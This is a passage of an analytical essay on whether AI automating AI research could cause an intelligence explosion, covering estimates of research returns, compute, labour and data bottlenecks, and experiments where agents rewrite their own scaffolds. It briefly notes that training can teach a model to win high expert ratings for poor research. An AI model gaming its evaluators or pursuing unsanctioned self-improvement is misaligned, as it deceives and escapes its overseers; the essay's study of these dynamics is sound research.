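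This is the best argument that the long history is relevant to AI. It uses one mechanism to explain why growth accelerated, why it stopped accelerating and what would have to change for the acceleration to resume. The new link would also be much faster than the old one, because a human researcher takes about 25 years to raise and educate, while a copy of an AI model can start work as soon as there is a chip to run it on.

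AI would restore the loop only if it could replace human researchers almost completely. Tractors and computers also turned money into useful work, yet growth in the richest countries stayed close to 2% a year, presumably because so much other work still needed people. The history also doesn't show how strong the new loop would be, because Kremer's and Roodman's exponents describe a world in which more researchers meant more births and new ideas took centuries to spread.

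The new link between output and AI researchers could also break. Birth rates fell because of millions of private decisions that equations for population growth did not include. The supply of AI researchers depends on far fewer people, mainly the investors and executives who pay for data centres and the governments that permit them. If they decided that the next increase in computing power was not worth the money or the risk, output would again stop turning into researchers, and an AI capability curve fitted to earlier years would not predict the change.

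## Estimates of how much AI research returns for the effort put in

If AI did all the research on a fixed supply of compute, progress would keep speeding up only if r, the returns to research, were above 1. Of the values for chips and for the US economy, one is above 1 and the other is below, so several researchers have tried to measure r in AI itself.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

The usual method is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. This works if both rates have been steady. Extra research speeds up the growth of efficiency in proportion to λ, and harder ideas slow it down in proportion to β. When growth is steady the two effects cancel, which requires

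λ × growth of research input = β × growth of efficiency

so the ratio of the growth rates equals λ/β, which is r. Nobody has to measure λ or β separately.

Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, makes this calculation with recent data in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He estimates that efficiency grows by 0.92 log points a year and research input by 0.86, which means that each year efficiency multiplies by about 2.5 (e^0.92) and research input by about 2.4 (e^0.86). Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an r of 1.07. Each doubling of research input has therefore come with a 2.1-fold rise in efficiency, barely more than the twofold rise that would sustain the next doubling.

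The 0.86 comes from staff numbers at leading AI companies since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four measurements that differ widely.

### The published estimates

The earliest estimate, now mainly of historical interest, is a value for computer chess in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assumed that AI had fully automated AI research and asked whether better software alone could then keep progress accelerating. Davidson and Thomas Houlden based their estimate in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) on computer vision. Ho and Parker Whitfill made separate estimates for language models and vision in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*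 (2025). The table gives these values as Tadepalli collected them, along with his own and one from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Estimate | Field and data | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Efficiency doubling times in several fields, against growth in inputs | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
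| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | Training efficiency of language models, against growth in staff and chips | 1 | – |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mostly the cost of running language models, against growth in staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are at or above 1, but only two of the ranges exclude values below 1. The estimates aren't independent. Tadepalli, for instance, takes his figures for OpenAI's staff from Ho and Whitfill, so an error in those figures would affect both.

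### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement is about what "efficiency" means. The next table shows each of the four measurements behind Tadepalli's 0.92 divided by the same growth in research input.

| What the researchers measured | Growth a year, in log points | r |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed science score, leaving out hardware gains | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed level, 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
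| Compute to reach a fixed score at recognising images | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that are the same at every scale, 2012–2023 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Tadepalli gives the first measurement half the weight, because the number of AI researchers that a stock of chips can run depends on how much computing power each one needs. This measurement also has the least data, covering a small set of models over about a year and a half.

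A broader price measure would give a far higher r. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI found the cost of a fixed level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. Dividing that by the same staff growth would put r at about 3. But only part of the fall is a return on software research. Prices also fall because chips improve and because competitors undercut whoever first offered a new ability. Companies can also spend more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run, which shifts the cost rather than removing it.

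The choice of research input matters as much. Tadepalli counts people at the leading companies. If he also counted compute for experiments, input would grow by 1.15 log points a year and r would drop to 0.80. If he counted research and engineering staff across the whole sector, whose number grows by only about 23% a year, r would be above 4. The right choice depends partly on whose work produces the gains. Leading companies use ideas from academic laboratories and one another, so counting only their own staff may miss some of the effort behind their progress.

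Selection bias probably pushes the estimates up. Researchers have long records of efficiency for chess, vision and language because AI succeeded there. A field where years of work achieved almost nothing is unlikely to have such a record. Companies also tune their models for popular benchmarks, which makes progress on those benchmarks look faster than progress in general. Emberson and Roodman think this tuning can't explain the whole fall in prices.

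The lowest value in the table, 0.10, reflects a different problem, which is that some efficiency gains depend on the scale of training. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, leaving only a 2.6-fold gain for a model of any size. An r that includes the scale-dependent gains therefore describes a period in which companies kept building bigger models, whereas the explosion in question would have to happen on fixed compute.

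Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme model, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and software quality. With 100 units of compute, improving the software from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving it to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more compute. They also offer a more hopeful explanation of Gundlach's result. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they or their AI systems would look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

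### Adding up the feedback loops

Even a correct r describes only part of the loop, because the rule that r must exceed 1 also assumes that doubling efficiency doubles research effort. That would be true if AI did all the research and twice as many copies could run on the same chips, but people still do much of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the September 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, replaces this assumption with something companies could measure.

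The paper describes AI progress as a network of *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The basic model has two loops that begin and end with software efficiency. In one, the efficiency that researchers have already achieved makes further progress easier or harder. In the other, which the paper calls the core loop, better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. A loop's strength is the product of its elasticities, and the total feedback is the sum of the loops' strengths. This total is the growth exponent p from the earlier equation, measured at one moment, and acceleration is self-sustaining when it is above 1.

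Suppose that 1% more efficiency directly raises the speed of progress by 0.5%. It also makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises the speed of progress by 0.2%. The core loop then contributes 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the total is 0.9, so growth gradually slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and the 0.2 rises to 0.3, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up instead.

Further loops run through money, since more capable AI earns revenue that pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues include these in a larger model but leave them out of their numerical estimate, mainly for simplicity and because they expect them to be slower. For the core loop, they rearrange the condition into three factors whose product must exceed 1:

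r × (extra research effort from more capability) × (extra capability from more efficiency)

They set r at 1, because efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. For the last factor, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across existing models, each doubling of training compute has come with a rise of about 4.5 points, and they assume that a doubling of efficiency does the same. This makes the last factor about 6.5 points per unit of natural log. The middle factor must therefore be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means acceleration sustains itself if one more ECI point raises research productivity by at least about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least that much more productive.

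The current value is probably lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with Anthropic's first coding agent. It was unclear then whether AI sped up engineers at all, but Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speed-up. A fourfold increase over 16 points is 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by about half. To reach the threshold, it would have to double research effort, which would have required a speed-up of more than nine times over the whole period.

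The 9% is a rough estimate, and most of its known flaws make it too high. Engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and a speed-up on their own tasks doesn't raise the output of the whole research process by as much. The engineers were also describing Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from a different model. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold. A 1.4-fold gain over 16 points would be only about 2% a point, and the loop would have to become about seven times stronger to sustain itself. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam similarly thinks it would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger.

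The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on r. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when every stage of building a model is included. With the same growth in research input, r would be about 2 and the threshold would fall to 7%, so even a true value of 9% would already exceed it. In a METR note, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

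The 9% is likely to change because it is an average over a period in which AI's help to researchers went from doubtful to constant. If the first 11 points doubled productivity and the last five doubled it again, the average would still be 9%, but the recent value would be 15%, which is at the threshold. This split is hypothetical, but a rise is plausible because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

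They also suggest calculating the middle factor from a company's spending. On older data, one more ECI point is worth as much as running 16% to 35% more copies of the AI. How much this adds to research as a whole depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI. For the factor to reach 0.15, that share would have to be about half at the upper end of the range and the whole budget at the lower end. AI companies don't publish the share, but it is changing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute that runs coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

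### Whether AI ideas are getting harder to find

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement in 2026 and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The economist Noah Smith summarised their argument in November on his blog, Noahpinion. They argue that AI progress has sped up, but research spending has risen so much that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They think this makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

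The rising cost of each unit of AI progress is a reason to doubt that acceleration could sustain itself, but a limited one. Bloom and colleagues also found rising costs in chip research, where returns were still high enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Whether the cost rises also depends on the unit of progress. A company that pays twice as much for each new ECI point may still be getting a constant return measured in efficiency, because each point takes proportionally more compute than the last. A more useful estimate would compare how fast the cost rises with how much research capacity the progress adds.

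One of Smith's two counterarguments draws on a study of Anthropic by METR, which guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in the company's progress. This suggests that the core loop is getting stronger, but Anthropic's compute was still growing, so the rate of progress could have been rising towards a new steady level even with r below 1.

The other comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who compares AI research with mathematics. He argues that in both fields a machine can check its answers, practise thousands of times and connect ideas from neighbouring subjects. In about three years, AI went from failing at four-digit addition to solving a famous open problem, and he expects similar progress in AI research. An automated researcher that works day and night at ten times human speed could do about 50 times as much in a week as a human one.

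A 50-fold increase in labour would produce a burst of progress if experiments could keep up, but it would not change r, which determines whether the burst continues once companies have made the switch. Patel's comparison with mathematics bears more directly on r, because it suggests that AI researchers might find improvements that people would have missed. If so, past returns on human research would underestimate future returns on AI research. The comparison is limited because checking a proof takes few resources, whereas checking whether a new training method works in a very large model can require an expensive training run.

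### What an r near 1 means

The estimate of 1.07 for r is too uncertain to establish that progress would accelerate. When Tadepalli drew his inputs at random from ranges that cover the published evidence, r was above 1 in 56% of draws, though he warns against reading such percentages as probabilities. He also adds a second condition, about how quickly AI takes over research tasks. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs.

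The next table shows how much the outcome depends on the value of r within this range. It assumes that AI does all the research, compute is fixed, λ is 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency takes nine months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | Time to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.81 times as long | 156 years | About 350 years |
| 0.83 | 1.10 times as long | 22 months | 12.2 years |
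| 1 | Equally long | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| 1.07 | 0.97 times as long | 6.8 months | 6.5 years |
| 1.89 | 0.80 times as long | 5 weeks | 3.3 years |
| 2.52 | 0.75 times as long | 20 days | 2.8 years |

The first and last rows are the ends of Tadepalli's range, so the same evidence is compatible with both progress that almost stops and a thousandfold rise in under three years. Close to 1, the exact value of r matters less than discussions of a threshold suggest. An r of 1.07 leads to a mathematical singularity and an r of 1 does not, but they reach a thousandfold rise only a year apart.

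The method underestimates r when growth in research effort suddenly speeds up, because efficiency takes time to respond. Suppose the true r is 1.4, with λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, and research effort has long grown by 0.5 log points a year. Efficiency then grows by 0.7 log points a year, and the ratio of the two growth rates correctly gives 1.4. If the growth of effort doubles to 1, efficiency at first still grows by 0.7, so the ratio drops to 0.7. It takes about 16 months to climb back above 1, and someone who measured r during those months would wrongly conclude that progress was bound to slow down. AI companies may be in such a period now, if their rapidly growing use of coding agents has added much to their research effort.

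These estimates all treat r as constant, which is probably a poor assumption. They come from human research, and AI may be good at different things. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. AI agents can easily pick the low apples, and the number of low apples depends on the kind of problem. An agent can try hundreds of ways to prompt a model or build better tools around it, because each test is quick. It can make less progress on the main training run, where testing an idea at full scale is slow and expensive. The returns might therefore be high for a while and then drop once the easy improvements are gone.

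Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt and describe two ways it can end. The first is that the improved step reaches a low ceiling. If the code that runs a model's calculations already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can at most double the speed. The second is a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad described, in which AI improves one necessary step but not another. A measurement of r taken during the spurt could be well above 1 but would be of little use for predicting progress once the improved step takes almost no effort.

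The constant could also underestimate future returns. AI might at first improve only at narrow tasks with checkable answers, and then, while doing that work, find a method that lets models learn from far less data. Such a discovery would make possible improvements that past research never reached, and no average of past returns would have predicted it.

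## Estimates of the limits set by human work, compute and data

An r above 1 leads to an explosion only if research effort grows along with AI efficiency. It might not, because copies of an AI researcher are of limited use without people to do the tasks AI does badly, chips to test ideas on, and data to train the next model.

A hypothetical 100-day research project illustrates Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. AI can do 90 days' worth of the work, such as writing code and analysing results, while the other 10 days' worth takes as long as before. If AI does its part ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, and if a hundred times faster, just under 11. Even if AI's part became instant, the other 10 days would remain, so the project can run at most ten times faster. Only shortening those 10 days would raise that limit, and cutting them to five would make it twentyfold.

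### How easily one input replaces another

The example assumes that extra work on the fast tasks doesn't reduce the work needed on the slow ones. In practice it often does a little, since a careful analysis can make an experiment unnecessary. The elasticity of substitution from Nordhaus's tests, or σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Here, σ is the percentage by which companies increase the compute they use per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If the relative price of compute halves, a company with a σ of 2 uses four times as much compute per worker, and compute takes up a larger share of its budget. A company with a σ of 0.5 uses only 1.4 times as much, and compute takes up a smaller share.

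How much a large number of AI researchers could achieve depends on whether σ is above or below 1. Suppose a laboratory spends equally on researchers and compute, and AI multiplies the researchers a hundredfold while compute stays the same. With a σ of 2, research output rises about 30-fold and would keep rising with more researchers. With a σ of 0.5, output nearly doubles, and no number of extra researchers could raise it beyond double. With a σ of 0, the extra researchers add nothing.

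### Human work: Tadepalli's two conditions

Simple models of research count researchers as if they were interchangeable. Tadepalli objects to this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If it were true, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same assumption makes enough copies of a weak AI as good as a strong one. Tadepalli's own model works as follows:

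1. Research consists of many tasks. AI can do a certain share of them, which he calls its capability, and people have to do the rest.
2. On the tasks AI can do, each unit of compute supplies a certain amount of work, which he calls efficiency. Doing the same task better also counts as efficiency.
3. The number of people and the amount of compute are fixed, and the company divides both among the tasks to get as much research done as possible.
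4. Extra work on one task only partly makes up for too little work on another, so σ is below 1.
5. Research improves AI technology, with diminishing returns. Better technology raises efficiency and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

If 100 researchers divide their time equally among ten tasks and AI takes over nine, all 100 can move to the tenth, which then gets ten times as much work as before. With a σ of 0, research can speed up at most tenfold, however cheap AI labour becomes. With a higher σ, plentiful work on the other nine tasks partly makes up for the shortage on the tenth. The table shows the greatest possible increase in research effort according to Tadepalli's formula.

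| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold | 6-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold | 370-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold | 134,000-fold |

The limit of ten is therefore the worst case for 90% automation. Nobody has measured σ for AI and human researchers. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which comes from a model of automation in the whole economy, and tries values from 0 to 0.83.

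An explosion can fail in two ways in this model. AI may become cheaper to run but take over new tasks too slowly, so that the people doing the remaining tasks limit the pace of research. Or AI may take over more tasks without becoming cheaper to run, so that the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. In the second case, a company with 100 researchers and enough compute to do the work of 900 more can never do more research than 1,000 people would, even if AI can do almost every task.

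Both returns must therefore exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns, called r in the previous section, at 1.07. The capability returns are the number of times the ceiling in the table doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

To estimate the capability returns, he needs to know how quickly AI is taking over research tasks. No company publishes this in enough detail, so he infers it from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more compute. He then uses the time people needed for 96 of METR's tasks to estimate how much working time goes into tasks of each length. On his estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Better software alone would then shrink the share of work that only people can do by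 about 69% a year. This gives capability returns of 3.45, so each doubling of research effort raises the ceiling about 11-fold.

Both central estimates are above 1, but the efficiency estimate is only just above it. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's random draws, though this again is not the probability of an explosion. Failure of the efficiency condition alone prevented an explosion in 37% of draws, and failure of the capability condition alone did so in 7%. The outcome depended most on how fast efficiency grew. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

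The capability estimate is less secure than the gap between 3.45 and 1 suggests. It depends on how common very long tasks are, and only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours. If Tadepalli had included tasks of more than one hour in that part of the estimate, the capability returns would have been about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 instead gives a value just above 1.3, and making both changes lowers it to about 0.5. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks. If AI is improving more slowly on research without them, the human-only share is also shrinking more slowly.

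In this model, "compute" means only the compute that runs AI researchers. Tadepalli leaves out the compute for training new models and for experiments, though he calls experiments one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. He also assumes that people always keep some share of the research tasks, and he counts an AI with far better research judgement than any person only as a more efficient worker on that task. Both assumptions make an explosion harder to reach in the model.

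### Compute for experiments

AI companies use most of their research compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. If AI multiplied the number of researchers, they would all be competing for the same chips to run their experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers can replace compute. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff during that time, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending grew, which implies a σ of 2.58. If this estimate is right, AI researchers could make up for a shortage of compute, and an r above 1 would be enough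 for an explosion.

The answer changes if researchers need experiments almost as large as the latest models. A company with ten times as much compute, whose models also take ten times as much to train, can run no more of these experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation with the number of such experiments in place of raw compute. Models had grown faster than compute had become cheaper, so the price of each experiment had risen, and it had risen faster than wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as they would if staff could not replace experiments. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

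If σ is near 0, extra AI researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments. An explosion on fixed compute would then require each discovery to make the next so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers would set it off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. A σ of exactly 1 would still be a serious obstacle, because only the labour part of research effort could grow. If labour accounts for a third of research spending, an explosion would require r to be above 3 instead of 1.

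Neither estimate of σ is reliable. Whitfill and Wu's only figure for research compute was for OpenAI in 2024, when it was a third of what the company spent on training, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. As they admit, this assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, which is a particular problem for their second estimate. The ratio is also doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs.

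The first estimate uses better data but fails a simple check. If raw compute were the right measure, allowing for the size of each company's models should have made no difference, but it changed the estimate from labour and compute being strong substitutes to their being near-perfect complements. The study gives good reason to take the bottleneck seriously but little evidence of how severe it is. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

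### Gains that depended on larger models

Compute can also limit how much a good idea helps after researchers have found it. The retraining experiments described earlier showed that most of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023 depended on scale. The revised version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lowers the estimate of the total gain from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold, or nearly 12 doublings. More than ten of those doublings came from two algorithmic changes.

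The larger change was the switch from LSTMs, which read text one word at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. In small experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the scale of training in 2023, the saving is 352-fold. Much of the progress credited to ten years of new ideas may therefore come from one idea from 2017, which saved more compute as companies trained larger models.

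Gundlach and colleagues give an example of how measures of algorithmic progress can mislead, because the result depends on the baseline. Suppose a company adopts one improvement, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, and afterwards only trains larger models. Its algorithms appear to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but compared with ordinary transformers they are always twice as efficient and don't improve at all.

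Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain from algorithms at very small scales was perhaps 20-fold over the whole period. Under Moore's law, hardware would have improved 32-fold in ten years. Limits on compute could also keep researchers from discovering some ideas, because a method that helps only in large models shows little benefit in a small test.

These numbers rest on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, while leading models have many thousands of times more. The experiments also cover methods only up to 2023, before reasoning models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale and leaves the comparison across scales to future work.

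### Making fixed compute go further

Whitfill and Wu describe the main reply to the bottleneck argument, which is that better researchers can design experiments more carefully, choose more promising ones and run them on smaller models. If results from a model a thousandth of full size also hold at full size, the compute for one full-size experiment is enough for a thousand small ones.

This would speed up research considerably, but a fixed thousandfold saving does not change whether progress can keep accelerating. Once every laboratory runs its tests at a thousandth of full size, compute again limits the number of tests. To sustain an explosion, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn more from the same compute. Choosing experiments better has a similar limit. If one test in a hundred now leads to an improvement, perfect choices would make research a hundred times more productive.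 After that, productivity could rise further only if each test produced a larger improvement.

Small tests can also be misleading. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues used fairly small models to work out how companies should divide a growing training budget between larger models and more text. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the recommended split included too little text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting this mistake increased efficiency 3.7-fold at 2023 scales. They also found that multiplying the gains from improvements tested one at a time predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the improvements produced only a 7.9-fold gain when combined. AI researchers may get better at predicting such interactions, but they will need some large runs to check their predictions.

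### How fast compute is growing

The supply of compute is currently growing quickly. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, and Epoch AI finds no statistically significant slowdown since then. In the earlier model with r below 1 and steadily growing compute, AI progress settles at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so a lasting fall from sixfold to 2.5-fold annual growth would eventually cut the rate of AI progress by about half.

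Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A Russian news report on the estimate, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), attributes most of the difference to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Li calculates that one of the newest Blackwell chips can do eight times as much agent work as its counterpart from the previous generation, but that the next generation should bring only a further 2.2-fold increase. In a test with a real model, the Blackwell chip reached about half its calculated speed.

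If experiments depend mainly on raw computing power, the supply of AI labour is now growing faster than the means of testing its ideas, and a low σ matters most in that situation. The number of agents is already a poor guide to research capacity. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they all ran on cheap models. In Tadepalli's terms, these agents would supply a great deal of labour for the tasks cheap models can do and none for the others. The agents themselves may also run short of chips for a while. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* warns of a shortage that would raise the price of the best models and push companies to run them more efficiently.

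Electricity and money may slow the growth of compute before chip technology does. By July 2026, AI was using tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI also found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year between 2019 and 2025. If AI's total power use doubled every year from 30 gigawatts, it would exceed the world's present electricity use in about seven years. Data centres also face local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

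Spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that faster growth would require dramatic economic changes. In June 2026, five of the largest technology companies were on course to spend more on investment than their operations brought in. The leading AI developers can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But if a company started with 10% of the world's AI compute and quadrupled its supply every year, while the world's total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would need the entire total within five years.

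### Data

Language models learn first from human writing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

The uncertainty about the stock of text matters less than it seems to. Following Hoffmann's correction, a company that quadruples its training compute doubles both the size of the model and the amount of text it trains on. If it does this every year, a stock ten times larger lasts only about three years longer. An explosion on fixed compute would not run into this limit in the same way, because a training run that uses no more compute needs no more text. Such an explosion would need ways to learn more from existing text.

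Researchers disagree about how much of past progress was of that sort. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and others arguing that most algorithmic progress helps models learn more from the same data, so data should not become a bottleneck. They also cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress comes from improving the data, such as by removing bad text and buying better examples. If Millidge is right, AI researchers who only improve the learning method are working on the less productive half of the problem. Filtering also looks like a one-time gain, since companies can remove the same duplicated pages only once.

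Developers can also use synthetic data, meaning text or problems that AI produces. A model that trains mainly on its own unchecked output can get worse, which is called model collapse. Synthetic data is much more useful when something outside the model can check it. If a model solves a hard mathematics problem in 2% of its attempts, a thousand attempts give about 20 correct solutions. A program that checks proofs can identify them, and training on them can make the model succeed more often. Developers can therefore use compute to produce new training data without more human writing.

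Companies extend this method with training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model gets a task, some tools and a score. An environment might contain a broken program and tests that the repaired version must pass. Developers can buy environments from specialist suppliers, though Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of how much developers spend on them. The supply of environments can grow with demand, unlike the stock of old text, and AI could help design them.

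The method works far less well for tasks that no program can score. Tests can show whether code runs faster, but not whether a research direction is worth two years of work. Developers can ask experts to judge, but that uses up scarce human time, and training can teach a model to produce work that the experts rate highly even though the research is poor. Developers can also wait for the actual results, but testing a new way of training large models may take months and a great deal of compute. The supply of experts or chips therefore limits how much data developers can get for these tasks.

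Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could improve rapidly at programming, mathematics and making algorithms more efficient while progressing slowly on messier work. The feedback loop needs only the abilities that improve AI, so a lack of data about good research judgement might weaken it, though a lack of data about nursing or diplomacy would not.

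### Which limits would stop an explosion

A shortage stops an explosion if it does not ease as AI improves and nothing else can replace the missing input. The need for large experiments would stop an explosion if σ is well below 1 and compute is fixed. The need for human work would also stop one if AI takes over new tasks too slowly.

Such a limit may still allow a large acceleration first, and its size depends heavily on σ. If AI could never do the last 10% of research tasks, research effort could rise at most tenfold with a σ of 0, or 370-fold with Tadepalli's 0.61. With the λ of 0.7 from the earlier examples, progress would become 5 or 63 times as fast. A doubling of efficiency that had taken nine months would take under two months in the first case and about four days in the second, until new ideas became harder to find and progress slowed again.

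Other limits only slow progress. A long training run sets a minimum time between one generation of AI and the next. A shortage of expert-written problems delays progress until companies have paid for more or AI can write its own.

A bottleneck that stops the software loop when compute is fixed may only slow the larger loop, in which revenue from AI pays for more chips. The speed of the larger loop depends on how long it takes to build power stations and chip factories, currently several years.

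## Experiments with self-improving programs and AI-assisted researchers

The estimates of r and of bottlenecks come mostly from records of how people did research. Researchers can also run part of the feedback loop directly. They let an AI system spend a few hours or days rewriting itself, or rewriting the code that trains a small model, and check whether later rounds bring larger or smaller gains than early ones. Most of these experiments change only the *scaffold*, also called a harness, which is the software that gives the language model its instructions, tools and memory and sets the rules for how it works through a task. The underlying model stays the same because training a new one in every round would cost too much.

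### Programs that rewrite their own scaffolds

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for most useful changes to an AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used tests instead of proofs. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats four steps:

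1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes this feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent takes a coding test, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the rewriting throughout, and the rules for choosing parents never changed. After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned, for example, to edit single lines instead of replacing whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. The new scaffold also raised the SWE-bench score of a different model,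 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19% to 59.5%.

Rewriting an agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at rewriting itself. Zhang and colleagues tested this by making the original agent do all the rewriting. The gains then tapered off quickly, which suggests that the improved agents were better at making improvements, as Yudkowsky's stricter definition of recursive self-improvement requires.

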